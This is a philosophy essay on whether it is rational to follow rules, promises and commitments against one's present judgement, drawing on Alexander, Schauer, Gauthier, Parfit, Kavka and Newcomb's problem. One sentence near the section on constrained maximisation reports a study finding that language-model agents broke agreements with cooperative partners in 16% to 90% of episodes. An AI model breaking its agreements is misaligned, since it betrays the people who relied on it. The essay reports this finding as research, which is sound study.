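Raz's exclusionary reasons avoid some of these difficulties, because they keep the merits of Ann's investment out of her decision instead of adding weight to one side. According to Almeida Ribeiro, Alexander replies that this assumes what it needs to prove. Alexander asks how it can be rational to act on anything other than the merits if they favour accepting.

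Even Raz does not think people should always exclude the merits, since he allows them to disregard an authority that has made a clear mistake. Almeida Ribeiro asks why the mistake has to be clear. One of Raz's own examples suggests an answer. If exactly one number in a long column is a fraction, you can see at a glance that a whole-number total is wrong, even if the error is tiny. But a total might be out by thousands and you couldn't tell without redoing the sum. Looking for a clear mistake doesn't involve the reasoning that the rule was there to replace. However, limiting the exception to clear mistakes means that a person should obey a rule that is badly but not obviously wrong, and anyone who has redone the sum and found the error still faces the gap.

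Almeida Ribeiro thinks these limits on rules make the gap smaller than Alexander fears. One reason to defer to rule-makers is that they know more than we do, but this reason disappears in cases they never thought about, such as that of a murderer who hopes to inherit. Other reasons, such as making court decisions predictable, can be weighed. The rule then gives an acceptable answer in most cases, which leaves a gap of "a manageable size". That seems true of most rules, but Alexander claims only that the gap is always possible, and its rarity is little help to someone who faces it.

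Other people can give someone a reason to obey a rule by punishing those who break it. Schauer argues that it may be right for a person to do what seems best and also right for someone in authority to stop them. Suppose police officers make ten mistakes in a thousand cases when they use their own judgement, and six when they follow a rule. Their superiors then have good reason to make them follow the rule, even if each officer has good reason to break it when it looks wrong.

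Rule-makers could penalise every breach, justified or not. American courts do something like this when they exclude evidence that the police seized illegally, even if seizing it was for the best. Schauer doubts that people could often bring themselves to punish someone who did the right thing. He suggests punishing only the breaches that turn out to be wrong, but punishing them very severely. If a justified breach is worth 10 to an official and an unjustified one brings a penalty of 190, the official will break the rule only when more than 95% sure of being right.

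Alexander replies that this would punish people harshly for honest mistakes, and that most of us would find that hard to do. In *Introduction to the Symposium on the Rationality of Rule-Following*, Alexander (2005) adds that penalties deter only those who care least about doing right, and that they can't deter secret breaches or judges whom nobody punishes. Postema thinks penalties corrupt people's judgement by making them consider something irrelevant to the case. He says we would not want judges to toss coins, even if the coins were right at least as often.

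Penalties can still be useful. If Ann agrees to pay a friend £500 whenever she accepts a late-night offer, she will usually do better to decline. But then she declines because the penalty has changed what is best for her. This doesn't explain why she should keep the rule when breaking it is best.

Ann's commitment might itself give her a reason to follow the rule. Alexander doubts that even a promise to someone else can give you a reason to do something when there are already moral reasons against it. He argues that if promising to commit a murder gave you any moral reason to commit it, you could make the murder a duty by promising enough people. He thinks the same is true of stealing a dime. His argument is about wrongdoing, so it doesn't settle whether a commitment could change what someone should do in a choice like Ann's, which wrongs nobody.

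In *The Rationality of Rule-Guided Behavior*, Shapiro questions the problem's underlying assumption that people who have adopted a rule remain free to break it. He suggests that adopting a rule constrains your future self, so you don't choose each time whether to comply. This may be true of people who find it unthinkable to break certain rules. But Ann can still pick up the telephone at eleven o'clock and say yes, and as long as she knows this, she can ask whether she should do it.

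### Is it rational not to ask?

Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, examines what she considers the best defence of keeping a commitment. It comes from Bratman's planning theory, which says it is rational to act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it, as long as your habits about when to reconsider serve you well in the long run. Someone with a good rule can therefore follow it without asking whether the present case is an exception, much as Holton thinks Tom should stop at two glasses without reconsidering.

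Even on Bratman's theory, this defence fails if people ask whether to follow the rule and conclude that they ought to break it. Sherwin therefore considers whether they are entitled not to ask. They may not be, because they may have evidence that this case is different, and epistemic rationality may require them to form a belief about it.

She discusses several philosophers who disagree about this. In the nineteenth century, W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who doubted that his ship was seaworthy, talked himself out of his doubts and sent it to sea with passengers aboard. The ship sank, and Clifford blamed him for stifling his doubts, which suggests that people must not ignore evidence they have. Thomas Kelly holds that evidence gives you a reason to believe what it supports, whether or not you care about the subject. If you stumble on strong evidence that Bertrand Russell was left-handed,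 you have a reason to believe that he was. Richard Feldman thinks epistemic rationality requires only that the beliefs you do form fit your evidence. He considers whether to think about a question at all a practical or moral matter.

An exchange between Kelly and Adam Leite brings the two sides closer. In Leite's example, you notice that many of the people leaving a building have dogs. This is evidence that the next person will have one, but it seems absurd that you must form a belief about it. Kelly answers that you never considered the question. If people must respond to evidence only when they are considering the question it bears on, someone who follows a rule without wondering about exceptions has done nothing wrong.

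Feldman's view seems better. Nobody could draw every conclusion that their evidence supports, as Sherwin agrees, so something has to determine which questions deserve thought, and the stakes seem the natural guide. Feldman's view also explains what the shipowner did wrong. He had a duty to find out whether his ship was safe because his passengers' lives depended on it. Sherwin considers a rule that people must think about whatever is important, but sees that it would not help her argument. If the duty to think is practical, a good practical reason for not thinking can override it.

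Sherwin therefore looks for a purely epistemic duty, and proposes that people must respond to evidence that threatens a belief they already hold. But a sensible rule-follower believes from the start that always following the rule will do better than judging each case, and that the rule will sometimes be wrong. Evidence that it is wrong today contradicts neither belief. Sherwin admits this, but says that her principle needs only "minor adjustments". She thinks the new evidence fits a more exact belief better, namely that the person will do best by always following the rule except in the present circumstances, so the person must adopt that belief.

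Sherwin's argument is weakest here. It turns a duty to correct beliefs that may be false into a much more demanding duty to refine beliefs that may well be true. The refined belief may also fit the evidence worse. Sherwin grants that the person may have reasoned badly or lack some of the facts, but she treats this as a practical worry when it is also evidence. The promise-keeper knows, or could find out, that most of their apparent exceptions are mistakes. Unless something distinguishes this exception from the others, their evidence does not support the belief that they should break the promise, and they can keep it without any conflict between the two kinds of rationality.

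Sherwin's conflict is real when the evidence for an exception is strong enough to survive this correction. She then has to say which kind of rationality should take priority. Richard Foley thinks people can weigh practical goals against epistemic ones, and gives the example of someone who can save the world from a demon by believing something false. Sherwin agrees that saving the world matters more, but she argues that this false belief plays no part in any later decision, whereas people who follow rules without thinking ignore evidence about what they are deciding. If they do this with one intention after another, she argues, they will never find out whether their habit of not thinking is a good one.

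They could find out by reviewing how their rules have worked after the decisions are over, as Ann does on Sundays. But at eleven o'clock Ann has already read the papers and formed a belief, so it doesn't matter to her whether people must form beliefs on the evidence they hold. She needs to know whether she may act against a belief she has, and Sherwin accepts Bratman's view that she may not. In *Temporally Extended Practical Rationality and the Ethics of Belief*, Sherwin extends her argument to promises and concludes that "we manage only by being imperfectly irrational."

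### Making the gap smaller

Schauer died in 2024, and in April 2026 the *Virginia Law Review* published a set of essays in his memory. *Foreword* (Kendrick, 2026) introduces them. Alexander says in his essay that neither he nor Schauer ever saw a solution to the gap, and that he still doesn't. Tushnet (2026), in *First-, Second-, and Third-Order Reasons in Legal Institutions, with First Amendment Examples*, asks what happens when institutions try to live with the gap.

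Suppose a supreme court notices that police chiefs refuse too many permits for demonstrations because they exaggerate the danger from hostile crowds. It can't hear every appeal, so it tells them to ignore hostile crowds altogether. Later, a chief follows the rule and issues a permit, but the court can see that this crowd was a good reason to refuse. If the court makes an exception, it has no record of how well chiefs will apply it. Chiefs may also invent exceptions for cases that seem similar. The court will then have to qualify the exception, and later limit the qualification, until the chiefs are more or less back to judging each case for themselves. The same could happen to Tom. If he allows himself a third glass at family weddings, he may later decide that an engagement party is similar enough to count.

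The court's alternative is to uphold a decision that it knows is wrong. Tushnet thinks this is sound in theory and that judges sometimes do it. In *Texas v. Johnson*, Justice Kennedy voted to protect a man who had burned an American flag, though he disliked the result. But Tushnet's intuition is that it takes "nerves of steel" and that most judges can't do it more than occasionally. Bail judges overruled more than half of an algorithm's recommendations to detain, which suggests he may be right about how hard people find it to follow a rule they disagree with.

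A useful rule should therefore rely on people's resolve no more than necessary. A high threshold for exceptions helps because it allows the exceptions people would find hardest to resist, which are often the ones most likely to be justified. It does little for someone who makes large errors, since a person convinced by a bad argument may think the case for breaking the rule is overwhelming.

Asking for a second person's consent can deal with large errors too. Suppose the promise-keeper may break a promise only if a friend agrees, and the friend is an equally good judge but makes different mistakes. The friend will accept about 16 of the 18 genuine exceptions and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones. Over the thousand promises, the two together come out about 140 ahead of someone who never breaks one, whereas the promise-keeper alone came out 310 behind. But if the friend has similar biases and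 accepts more than a third of the false exceptions, making no exceptions would be better.

A waiting period does something similar with one person, if the mistakes come from a passing mood. Suppose that after a night's sleep 40 of the 49 false exceptions no longer look convincing, while 16 of the 18 genuine ones still do. Waiting then leaves the promise-keeper 70 ahead of someone who makes no exceptions. But some good opportunities won't last until morning. Ann's offer expires at midnight, so a rule to wait until morning would make her refuse it. If half of the 16 genuine exceptions had to be taken at once, the promise-keeper would end up 10 behind.

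People also need a way to change a rule that has stopped working, but it is a bad idea to change it while deciding the case that made them doubt it. Sherwin's *Judges as Rulemakers* discusses Schauer's argument that judges who make rules while settling a particular dispute fall into biases that distort the rules. She is convinced that the danger is real, but thinks he may be too hard on judge-made law as a whole. A surprising case can reveal a fault that nobody would have noticed otherwise.

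Ann can get most of the benefit with less of the danger if she reconsiders her rule when a case makes her doubt it, but applies any change only to later cases. If she thinks on Tuesday night that her fifty-pound limit is too low, she can note it and reconsider the limit on Sunday, for future offers only. Changing the rule can't get her Tuesday's investment, so wanting that investment gives her no motive to change it. Alexander (2026) suggests a similar delay for courts. When a court finds that it has misread the constitution, but that the misreading works better than the correct reading, he would have it keep the misreading for a fixed number of years so that legislators have time to amend the text.

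If Tuesday's offer is good and the limit really is too low, the delay means Ann will turn down the investment that showed her the rule was wrong.

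## Dispositions that pay because others can predict you

Ann keeps her rule because she judges badly late at night, and Tom keeps his because what he wants will change during the party. Even someone with perfect judgement and steady desires can gain from a rule against acting on their conclusions, if other people can predict what they will do.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a well-known example. A man is lost in the desert and close to death when a driver stops. The driver reads faces well, and will take him to town only if the man is going to pay him when they arrive. Once they arrive, the man will be safe and will gain nothing by paying. If he always does what is best for him from that moment on, he won't pay. The driver sees this and leaves him to die.

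The man correctly thinks that once he is in town he would be better off keeping the money, and he wants the same things throughout. His trouble is that the driver can tell he would act on that conclusion.

*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* discusses a version in which the rescuer predicts perfectly and asks for only one cent. It suggests that evolution put people's ancestors through many tests of this kind, which is why people feel they ought to do some things that will bring them no benefit. One reader replies that ordinary decision theory explains why people pay, because most people hate breaking promises and are bad at hiding a lie. If the man would feel bad enough about cheating the driver, paying is his best option. That is probably why most real hitchhikers would pay, but it doesn't cover the harder case of a man who wouldn't feel bad enough.

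Threats depend on prediction too. A robber who threatens to shoot you unless you open your safe expects you to give up the gold inside rather than be shot. If he knew you would refuse no matter what he did, he would gain nothing by threatening you. *Rational Irrationality* (2005) describes a society of perfectly rational people who can always tell whether someone is sincere. One of them straps on a bomb and becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out every threat whatever the consequences. The others then hand over whatever this person demands, because that is better than dying. Their best defence is to become threat-ignorers and make sure everyone knows it.

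The same essay mentions the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but can then no longer swerve. By contrast, the hitchhiker in town can still keep his money, and someone disposed to ignore threats can still give in. Because these two have only a disposition to choose in a certain way, we can ask whether they should act on it when the time comes.

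### When it pays to cooperate with cooperators

David Gauthier built a theory of morality on cases like these, which he set out most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He starts with two people who have agreed to help each other, and who each care only about their own payoff:

| | The other person keeps the agreement | The other person breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| You keep it | 2/3 | 0 |
| You break it | 1 | 1/3 |

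In this prisoner's dilemma, you get 1/3 more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other person does. But if you both break it for that reason, you each get 1/3, when you could have had 2/3 by keeping it.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for them in each case, so they always break the agreement. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with people they take to be constrained maximisers too, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would.

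*Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) examines two arguments about whether straightforward maximisers do better than constrained ones. In the first, they do better because someone who is ready to cheat gets more, whatever the chance that the other person will cooperate. Gauthier prefers the second argument, and replies to the first that this chance depends on which disposition you have. If everyone can see what everyone else is like, constrained maximisers will cooperate with one another and get 2/3, while nobody will cooperate with a straightforward maximiser, who will get 1/3.

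Real people are harder to read than that, but Gauthier thinks they are translucent, meaning that others can judge them better than by guessing. Whether constrained maximisation pays then depends on three quantities:

- r, the share of people who are constrained maximisers (this is not the r in Heiner's condition)
- p, the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate
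- q, the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will wrongly trust them and get nothing

Without any cooperation or cheating, everyone gets 1/3. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, and then has a chance p of gaining a further 1/3. With probability 1 − r they meet a straightforward maximiser, and then have a chance q of losing their 1/3. On average they get

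1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser can gain only by cheating a constrained one. They meet one with probability r, and then have a chance q of getting 1 instead of 1/3. On average they get

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The first amount is larger if rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which simplifies to rp > (r + 1)q. Dividing by rq gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (r + 1)/r

If half of all people are constrained maximisers, r is 1/2 and the right side is 3, so constrained maximisers do better only if they are more than three times as likely to cooperate with each other as to be cheated by a straightforward maximiser. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, and someone meets 100 people. A constrained maximiser cooperates with 40 of the 50 people like themselves and is cheated by 10 of the 50 straightforward maximisers, for a total of about 43.3. A straightforward maximiser cheats 10 people and gets a total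 of 40. If p were 0.6 and q were 0.3, the ratio would be only 2, and the constrained maximiser would get about 38.3 while the straightforward maximiser would get about 43.3.

The condition resembles Heiner's, since p/q measures how well people tell good opportunities to cooperate from bad ones. If constrained maximisers only had to do better than people who never cooperate and never cheat, the threshold would be (1 − r)/r, which is Heiner's threshold when gains and losses are equal. Gauthier's threshold is always exactly 2 higher, because constrained maximisers also give up the gains from cheating. So however trustworthy other people are, constrained maximisation is advantageous only if p is more than twice q.

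The condition is also much harder to satisfy when constrained maximisers are rare. If they make up only a tenth of the population, the ratio must exceed 11. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, constrained maximisation is advantageous only if more than a third of people already practise it. If people copy whoever is doing better, cooperation will spread in a group that starts above that share and die out in one that starts below it.

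Franssen's (1994) *Constrained maximization reconsidered* adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, as when one cooperator recognises another and keeps the agreement, but the second mistakes the first for a cheat and breaks it. Suppose half of all people are constrained maximisers, and everyone judges others independently and with the same accuracy. If these mismatches ended in no deal, people would have to judge correctly about 79% of the time for constrained maximisation to be advantageous. Counting them as exploitation lowers this to 75%, because the cooperator who breaks the agreement gains 2/3 compared with no deal, while the one who keeps it loses only 1/3.

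Franssen's main criticism is that Gauthier's argument may work only for a single person joining a population of simple rule-followers. For that person, r, the share of people disposed to cooperate, is already fixed. But if everyone is choosing a disposition at once, r depends on what they all choose, and each has to guess whether enough of the others will choose to cooperate.

Some critics think it is incoherent to call cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma rational, because the payoffs are supposed to show what a rational person would choose. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, answers that payoffs can describe what each person prefers when nobody else's choice is involved. That leaves open what they should do when they interact.

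In Sugden's example, a footballer has to pass to a teammate, and there is no time to talk. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance if they go different ways. Going right seems obviously correct, but a player who asks "What should I do, given what I expect from him?" can conclude only that he should go the way he expects the other to go. The players easily find the answer if they ask "What should we do?" instead. Sugden calls this team reasoning and thinks constrained maximisation is a form of it.

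That is a good account of how people find an arrangement that suits them both. Once a footballer expects his teammate to go right, going right is also best for him individually, but someone who expects a partner to keep an agreement can still do better by breaking it. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, connects Gauthier's theory with resolute choice, which would have Tom carry out his morning plan. On this view, a constrained maximiser cooperates even in the last of a series of dealings, when cooperating brings no future benefit. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, use resolute choice to argue that it can be rational for AI agents to keep their contracts, although the language models they tested broke agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes.

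### The toxin puzzle

The hitchhiker may feel that he owes the driver something for rescuing him, which complicates the case. The philosopher Gregory Kavka found a case without this complication. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) quotes his original description from 1983. An eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money. If you form the intention, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you can then change your mind.

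Most people would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but the billionaire pays only for the intention to drink the toxin, not for drinking it. Tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will not change that. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink and every reason not to, so it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to do it. You could give yourself a reason by betting a friend a large sum that you will drink, but Kavka rules out such arrangements.

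In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) gives the billionaire a fallible lie detector. According to Wapner, current methods are right about 70% to 80% of the time. At 75%, someone who sincerely says they will drink the toxin has a 75% chance of getting the million dollars, and someone who is lying has a 25% chance. Even with a poor detector, a sincere intention is therefore worth half a million dollars more on average than a lie. But following the model means taking an action that Wapner calls irrational, so a rational player can't use it.

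Kavka had earlier noticed a similar problem with nuclear deterrence, which Kroon describes in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996). Suppose a country can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, and that this intention is almost certain to work. Forming it then seems both prudent and right. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill vast numbers of people for no purpose. Kavka concluded that nobody who was both rational and morally good could form this intention, so a good leader might have to become less moral or less rational to protect the country. Kroon argues instead that fully rational people can intend to retaliate even though they know that retaliating would be irrational.

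Gauthier accepted that people can't form such an intention if they think carrying it out would be irrational. But in the 1980s he thought retaliating could be rational. On his view at the time, a rational person could also intend to drink the toxin, because they could expect to do better by planning to drink it and then drinking it than by having no such plan. Whether a rational person can win the million therefore seems to depend on whether drinking the toxin would be rational once the money was in the bank.

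### Does a good disposition make the act rational?

On Gauthier's theory, a disposition is rational if having it will make your life go best, as far as you can tell, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. The hitchhiker should be trustworthy, because otherwise he will die in the desert, so it is rational for him to pay in town even though paying is worse for him.

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that this does not follow. He thinks it can be rational to give yourself a disposition and still irrational to act on it, which he calls rational irrationality. He illustrates this with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children, one by one, unless the man opens his safe. Even if he does, the robber may kill them all to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short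 time. In an earlier version of the case, which *Rational Irrationality* quotes, he reels about the room saying, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." The robber can't get anything from someone in this state, so he can only leave.

Taking the drug was plainly rational. But while its effect lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are good for the man, since they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore changed the case so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts then achieve nothing, but they still come from a disposition that is best for the man to have. On Gauthier's theory they are rational, which is very hard to believe. Even David Hume, who put few limits on what a rational person might want, required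 that person to try to get it, and the drugged man is trying to frustrate his own aims.

In Parfit's other main case, you and he share a desert island and can each see the other's dispositions. You have a bomb and have become a threat-fulfiller, hoping to make him your slave. His only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, which should keep him safe because you will see that threats are pointless. But in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow both of you up unless he gives you a coconut. If he acts on his disposition, he will refuse to give up the coconut and die.

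Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for him to refuse. He later revised his theory, and Parfit suggests a further revision that would avoid the problem. The table shows how each version applies to the coconut.

| Version | Acting on a disposition is rational if… | What Parfit should do |
|---|---|---|
| A | you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better | Refuse, and die |
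| B | you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better | Give in, unless it has already done him more good than it will now do harm |
| C | you have reason to believe that having it now is making your life go better | Give in |

Version B handles the original case, since Parfit's disposition has turned out to be a disaster. But suppose the disposition had saved his life some years ago. He would then have gained more from it than he is about to lose, so Version B implies that he should refuse the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed and he would soon be free. The disposition's past benefit seems a poor reason to let it kill him now.

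Version C avoids this result, but it also undermines Gauthier's defence of promises. Being trustworthy helped the hitchhiker in the desert, but it only costs him money once he is in town. On version C, he should therefore stop being trustworthy long enough to keep the money. People could break some ordinary promises in the same way, quickly and in secret, before anyone has to decide whether to trust them again. To say that the hitchhiker should pay, Gauthier has to use a version on which people should sometimes die for a coconut.

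He might reply that a truly trustworthy person can't break a promise, and that it makes no sense to say people ought to do what they can't. But if this excuses the promise-keeper, it also excuses someone disposed to ignore threats who can't bring himself to give up the coconut. Parfit thinks both could have acted differently in the relevant sense, because only their own dispositions prevented them.

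Gauthier eventually gave up part of his view. Kroon reports that by 1994 he thought it would be irrational to carry out an apocalyptic threat, even for someone who had reasonably expected to gain by making it. An important difference between promises and failed threats is that the hitchhiker who pays is still much better off than if he had been the kind of person who doesn't, whereas someone who carries out a failed threat to blow everyone up would have done better never to make it. This fits the common feeling that commitment matters more for promises. But someone whose life the disposition has already saved is also better off for having had it, so Parfit's second version of the coconut case remains a problem.

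### Two objections to Gauthier's argument

David Lewis agreed with Gauthier that it can be rational to intend to retaliate, but denied that retaliating would be rational if deterrence failed. Gauthier answered that people who accept a policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires.

Parfit replies on Lewis's behalf that such policies can work without the actions. In the toxin puzzle, the money depends on intending to drink, not on drinking. The drug works because the father is in an irrational state, and beating his children is only a side effect. Someone can think they should take a medicine that they know will make them sick, without thinking that the sickness does them any good. In the same way, a person can accept the irrational acts that come with a useful disposition.

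Shelly Kagan objected to Gauthier's original argument for his theory. Gauthier began with the standard theory of self-interest, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the person doing it. He then argued that people who accept his theory will do better because they can more easily become trustworthy. The standard theory therefore implies that it is rational to switch to his, and he concluded that his theory is true. Kagan pointed out that the two theories contradict each other, so Gauthier's is false if the standard theory is true, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter that it favours switching.

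Gauthier later dropped the standard theory as his starting point and argued directly that people do better if they accept his own theory. But that is at most a practical reason to believe his theory, not evidence that it is true. He grants that if a demon rewarded false beliefs about rationality, it could be rational to hold them.

Parfit and Gauthier agree on several points. Parfit accepts that people should try to acquire whatever dispositions are best for them, because acquiring one is itself an act that benefits them. He also accepts that they can't then always act rationally by the standard theory. The hitchhiker acts irrationally in the desert if he could make himself trustworthy and doesn't, but if he does, he will act irrationally in town by keeping his promise. Parfit thinks he should still make himself trustworthy, and allows that he might have to believe Gauthier's theory to do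 it. Gauthier accepts that keeping a promise can be worse for the person who keeps it, and that his verdict on the drugged father may seem counterintuitive.

The remaining dispute is whether it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay once he is in town. Gauthier at one point called "rationality" a technical term, but if he could define it however he liked, his conclusion would be trivial. The question also matters to the hitchhiker, who must decide whether to pay. He faces a version of what Alexander calls the gap, even though he had the best possible reasons to become a person who pays.

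### Choosing a whole policy

Some decision theories support Gauthier's conclusions about what to do without basing an act's rationality on the disposition behind it. They differ from the standard approach most clearly in Newcomb's problem, where you can take either the first of two boxes or both. The second box always contains a thousand dollars. The first contains a million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, and you can't see inside the first.

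Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would cause. Nothing you do now can change what is in the first box, so they would take both boxes and be a thousand dollars better off whatever it contains. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how well they can expect to do given that they choose it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they take only the first box, because people who do so get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000.

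Evidential decision theorists can expect to end up richer than causal decision theorists, so they can ask, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" The usual reply is that a predictor who rewards irrational people will make them rich without making them rational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, thinks this reply shows only that causal decision theory is consistent. He finds it more telling that evidential decision theorists also do badly in some cases.

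In a version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, both boxes are transparent. Someone who sees a million dollars in the first box and a thousand in the second has no reason, on either theory, to leave the thousand. The predictor expects this, so followers of both theories nearly always find the first box empty. People who would take only the first box, whatever they saw in it, nearly always find a million there.

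Meacham also describes a case by Frank Arntzenius in which causal decision theorists do better. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Under either prediction, betting on the Red Sox has the better payoff, so an evidential decision theorist bets on them every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees, and can expect to gain $7.

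In both cases, evidential decision theorists would do better by choosing a policy before learning anything and then following it. This was not true of the ideal reasoner, because its plan had no effect on which signal it saw. With the transparent boxes, what you see depends on what you would do if you saw it. The best plan to make in advance is to take one box, but anyone who decides after looking will take both.

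Meacham proposes a rule for people in this position, which he calls cohesive decision theory. You identify the complete strategy, covering every choice you might face, that looks best from your initial point of view, before you had any evidence, and then do what it prescribes for your present situation. On this rule, you should take one transparent box even when you can see that taking both would get you a thousand dollars more. The hitchhiker should also pay, because a strategy of paying gets people out of the desert. He should do so even if he never promised to pay or made himself trustworthy beforehand, as long as he would have bound himself to pay if he could.

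### Is it irrational, or just unlucky, to be unable to bind yourself?

Defenders of standard decision theory can accept that people who follow it sometimes do badly, but blame the situation rather than the theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue for this with a case they call Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. She may eat any pieces she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden.

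At each piece, Eve reasons that taking one more can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. If she takes only finitely many others, she can have this one and stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway and may as well have this one too. So as long as her choice about this piece won't affect her later choices, she should take it. Reasoning this way each time, she takes every piece and has to leave. In Meacham's version, the whole apple is worth 1 to her and being expelled is worth −10, so she ends up with −9 when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece.

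Arntzenius and colleagues think each of Eve's choices is rational. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and wants only what is best for her. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Eve would be fine if she could irrevocably bind herself at the start to take a million pieces and then stop. Since she can't, Arntzenius and colleagues say that she, like any rational people in her position, is punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* later calls the result puzzling, because someone like Eve can be led into a sure loss even though her preferences have no obvious defect.

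Meacham objects that this defence only shows that Eve would have been fine in a different situation, one where she could bind herself. In Satan's Apple she can't, yet cohesive decision theory still permits her to stop after finitely many pieces. So standard decision theory can't be excused on the grounds that no theory could avoid the bad result.

The defence also has an awkward consequence for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists. If we ignore bad results that arise only for people who can't bind themselves, evidential decision theory no longer has a problem with the transparent boxes or the baseball bets, because its followers would bind themselves before they learned anything. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made the prediction before you were born, binding yourself now can't affect it, so a causal decision theorist will still take both boxes and end up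 with a thousand dollars.

Meacham seems right that an inability to bind oneself doesn't excuse a theory's poor results if people who follow another theory do well without binding themselves. But doing well in these cases doesn't settle which theory is correct. The robber's victim also does well by taking the drug, and nobody concludes that burning his manuscripts is sensible. A supporter of policy choice can answer that the robber responds to the victim's state of mind, while the driver in the desert cares only whether the hitchhiker will pay. The hitchhiker would be rescued however he decides, as long as he would pay, so the driver isn't rewarding irrationality as such. That makes the hitchhiker's success better evidence for paying than the victim's is for his crazy acts, but it still doesn't show that paying is rational once the hitchhiker has reached town.

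Meacham rejects the complaint that cohesive decision theory ignores what a person now knows, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for people with different evidence. The theory does leave out the person's present view of which strategy is best, but he thinks it begs the question to insist that this view should decide the matter. He thinks we should judge the theory by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

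By that test, the coconut case is a serious problem for cohesive decision theory. Suppose that before Parfit reached the island, he expected to do best by ignoring every threat, because anyone who saw that he gave in to deadly threats would make them. Cohesive decision theory then requires him to refuse to hand over the coconut and die, just as the first version of Gauthier's theory did. Parfit's own view lets him hand over the coconut, but it also implies that the hitchhiker would be irrational to pay. If the hitchhiker believes this in the desert, and always does what he believes is rational, the driver will leave without him.

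## Whether false beliefs can be worth having

A false belief could save the life of the hitchhiker in the desert. Even if Parfit is right that paying the driver in town is irrational, a hitchhiker who wrongly thinks it is rational, and who always does what he thinks is rational, will pay. The driver will therefore take him.

Ann's rule, by contrast, changes what she does without changing her opinion. But if people sometimes do better by not acting on their best-supported conclusions, they might also sometimes do better by not believing them.

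### From restraining action to changing belief

The case for a standing rule has five steps:

1. In some kinds of situation, a person does better overall if their best-supported conclusions don't decide what they do.
2. The person can tell in advance which situations these are.
3. They have some way to stop their conclusions from deciding.
4. If this arrangement stops helping, they can find out and change it.
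5. So they have good reason to adopt it.

Suppose that instead of making a rule, Ann persuades herself that everyone who offers an investment after nine at night is a swindler. She turns down the same offers, and the first three steps still hold, but the fourth does not. With a rule, Ann can later check how many of the offers she refused would have paid off, and relax the rule if it has cost her too much. If she thinks they were all swindles, she has no reason to check. When she hears that someone made money from one of them, she will assume the money is about to disappear.

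Ann's false belief also affects more than the decisions she wanted it for. In *Theoretical philosophy*, a set of lecture slides on the ethics of belief, Gava quotes Richard Foley's warning that getting yourself to believe one thing often means changing your mind about an enormous number of others. If Ann believes that all late-night offers are swindles, she should also conclude that the friend who made hers is a crook and that she ought to warn people, whereas her rule commits her to neither conclusion.

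Someone who sees that a belief has become harmful may still be unable to get rid of it. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, imagines an agnostic who decides that she would be better off believing in God. She can't believe at will, so she follows Pascal's advice and immerses herself in religious ritual, keeps company with believers and copies them until she is sincerely convinced. Then a despot seizes power and begins persecuting believers. She knows that her faith is now dangerous, but she still has it, because the danger is no evidence that God does not exist. If the despot had come to power while she was still working on her conversion, she would have stopped. Now she needs a second project to undo the first, whereas Ann could drop her rule in an afternoon.

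### Choosing a falsehood without knowing the truth

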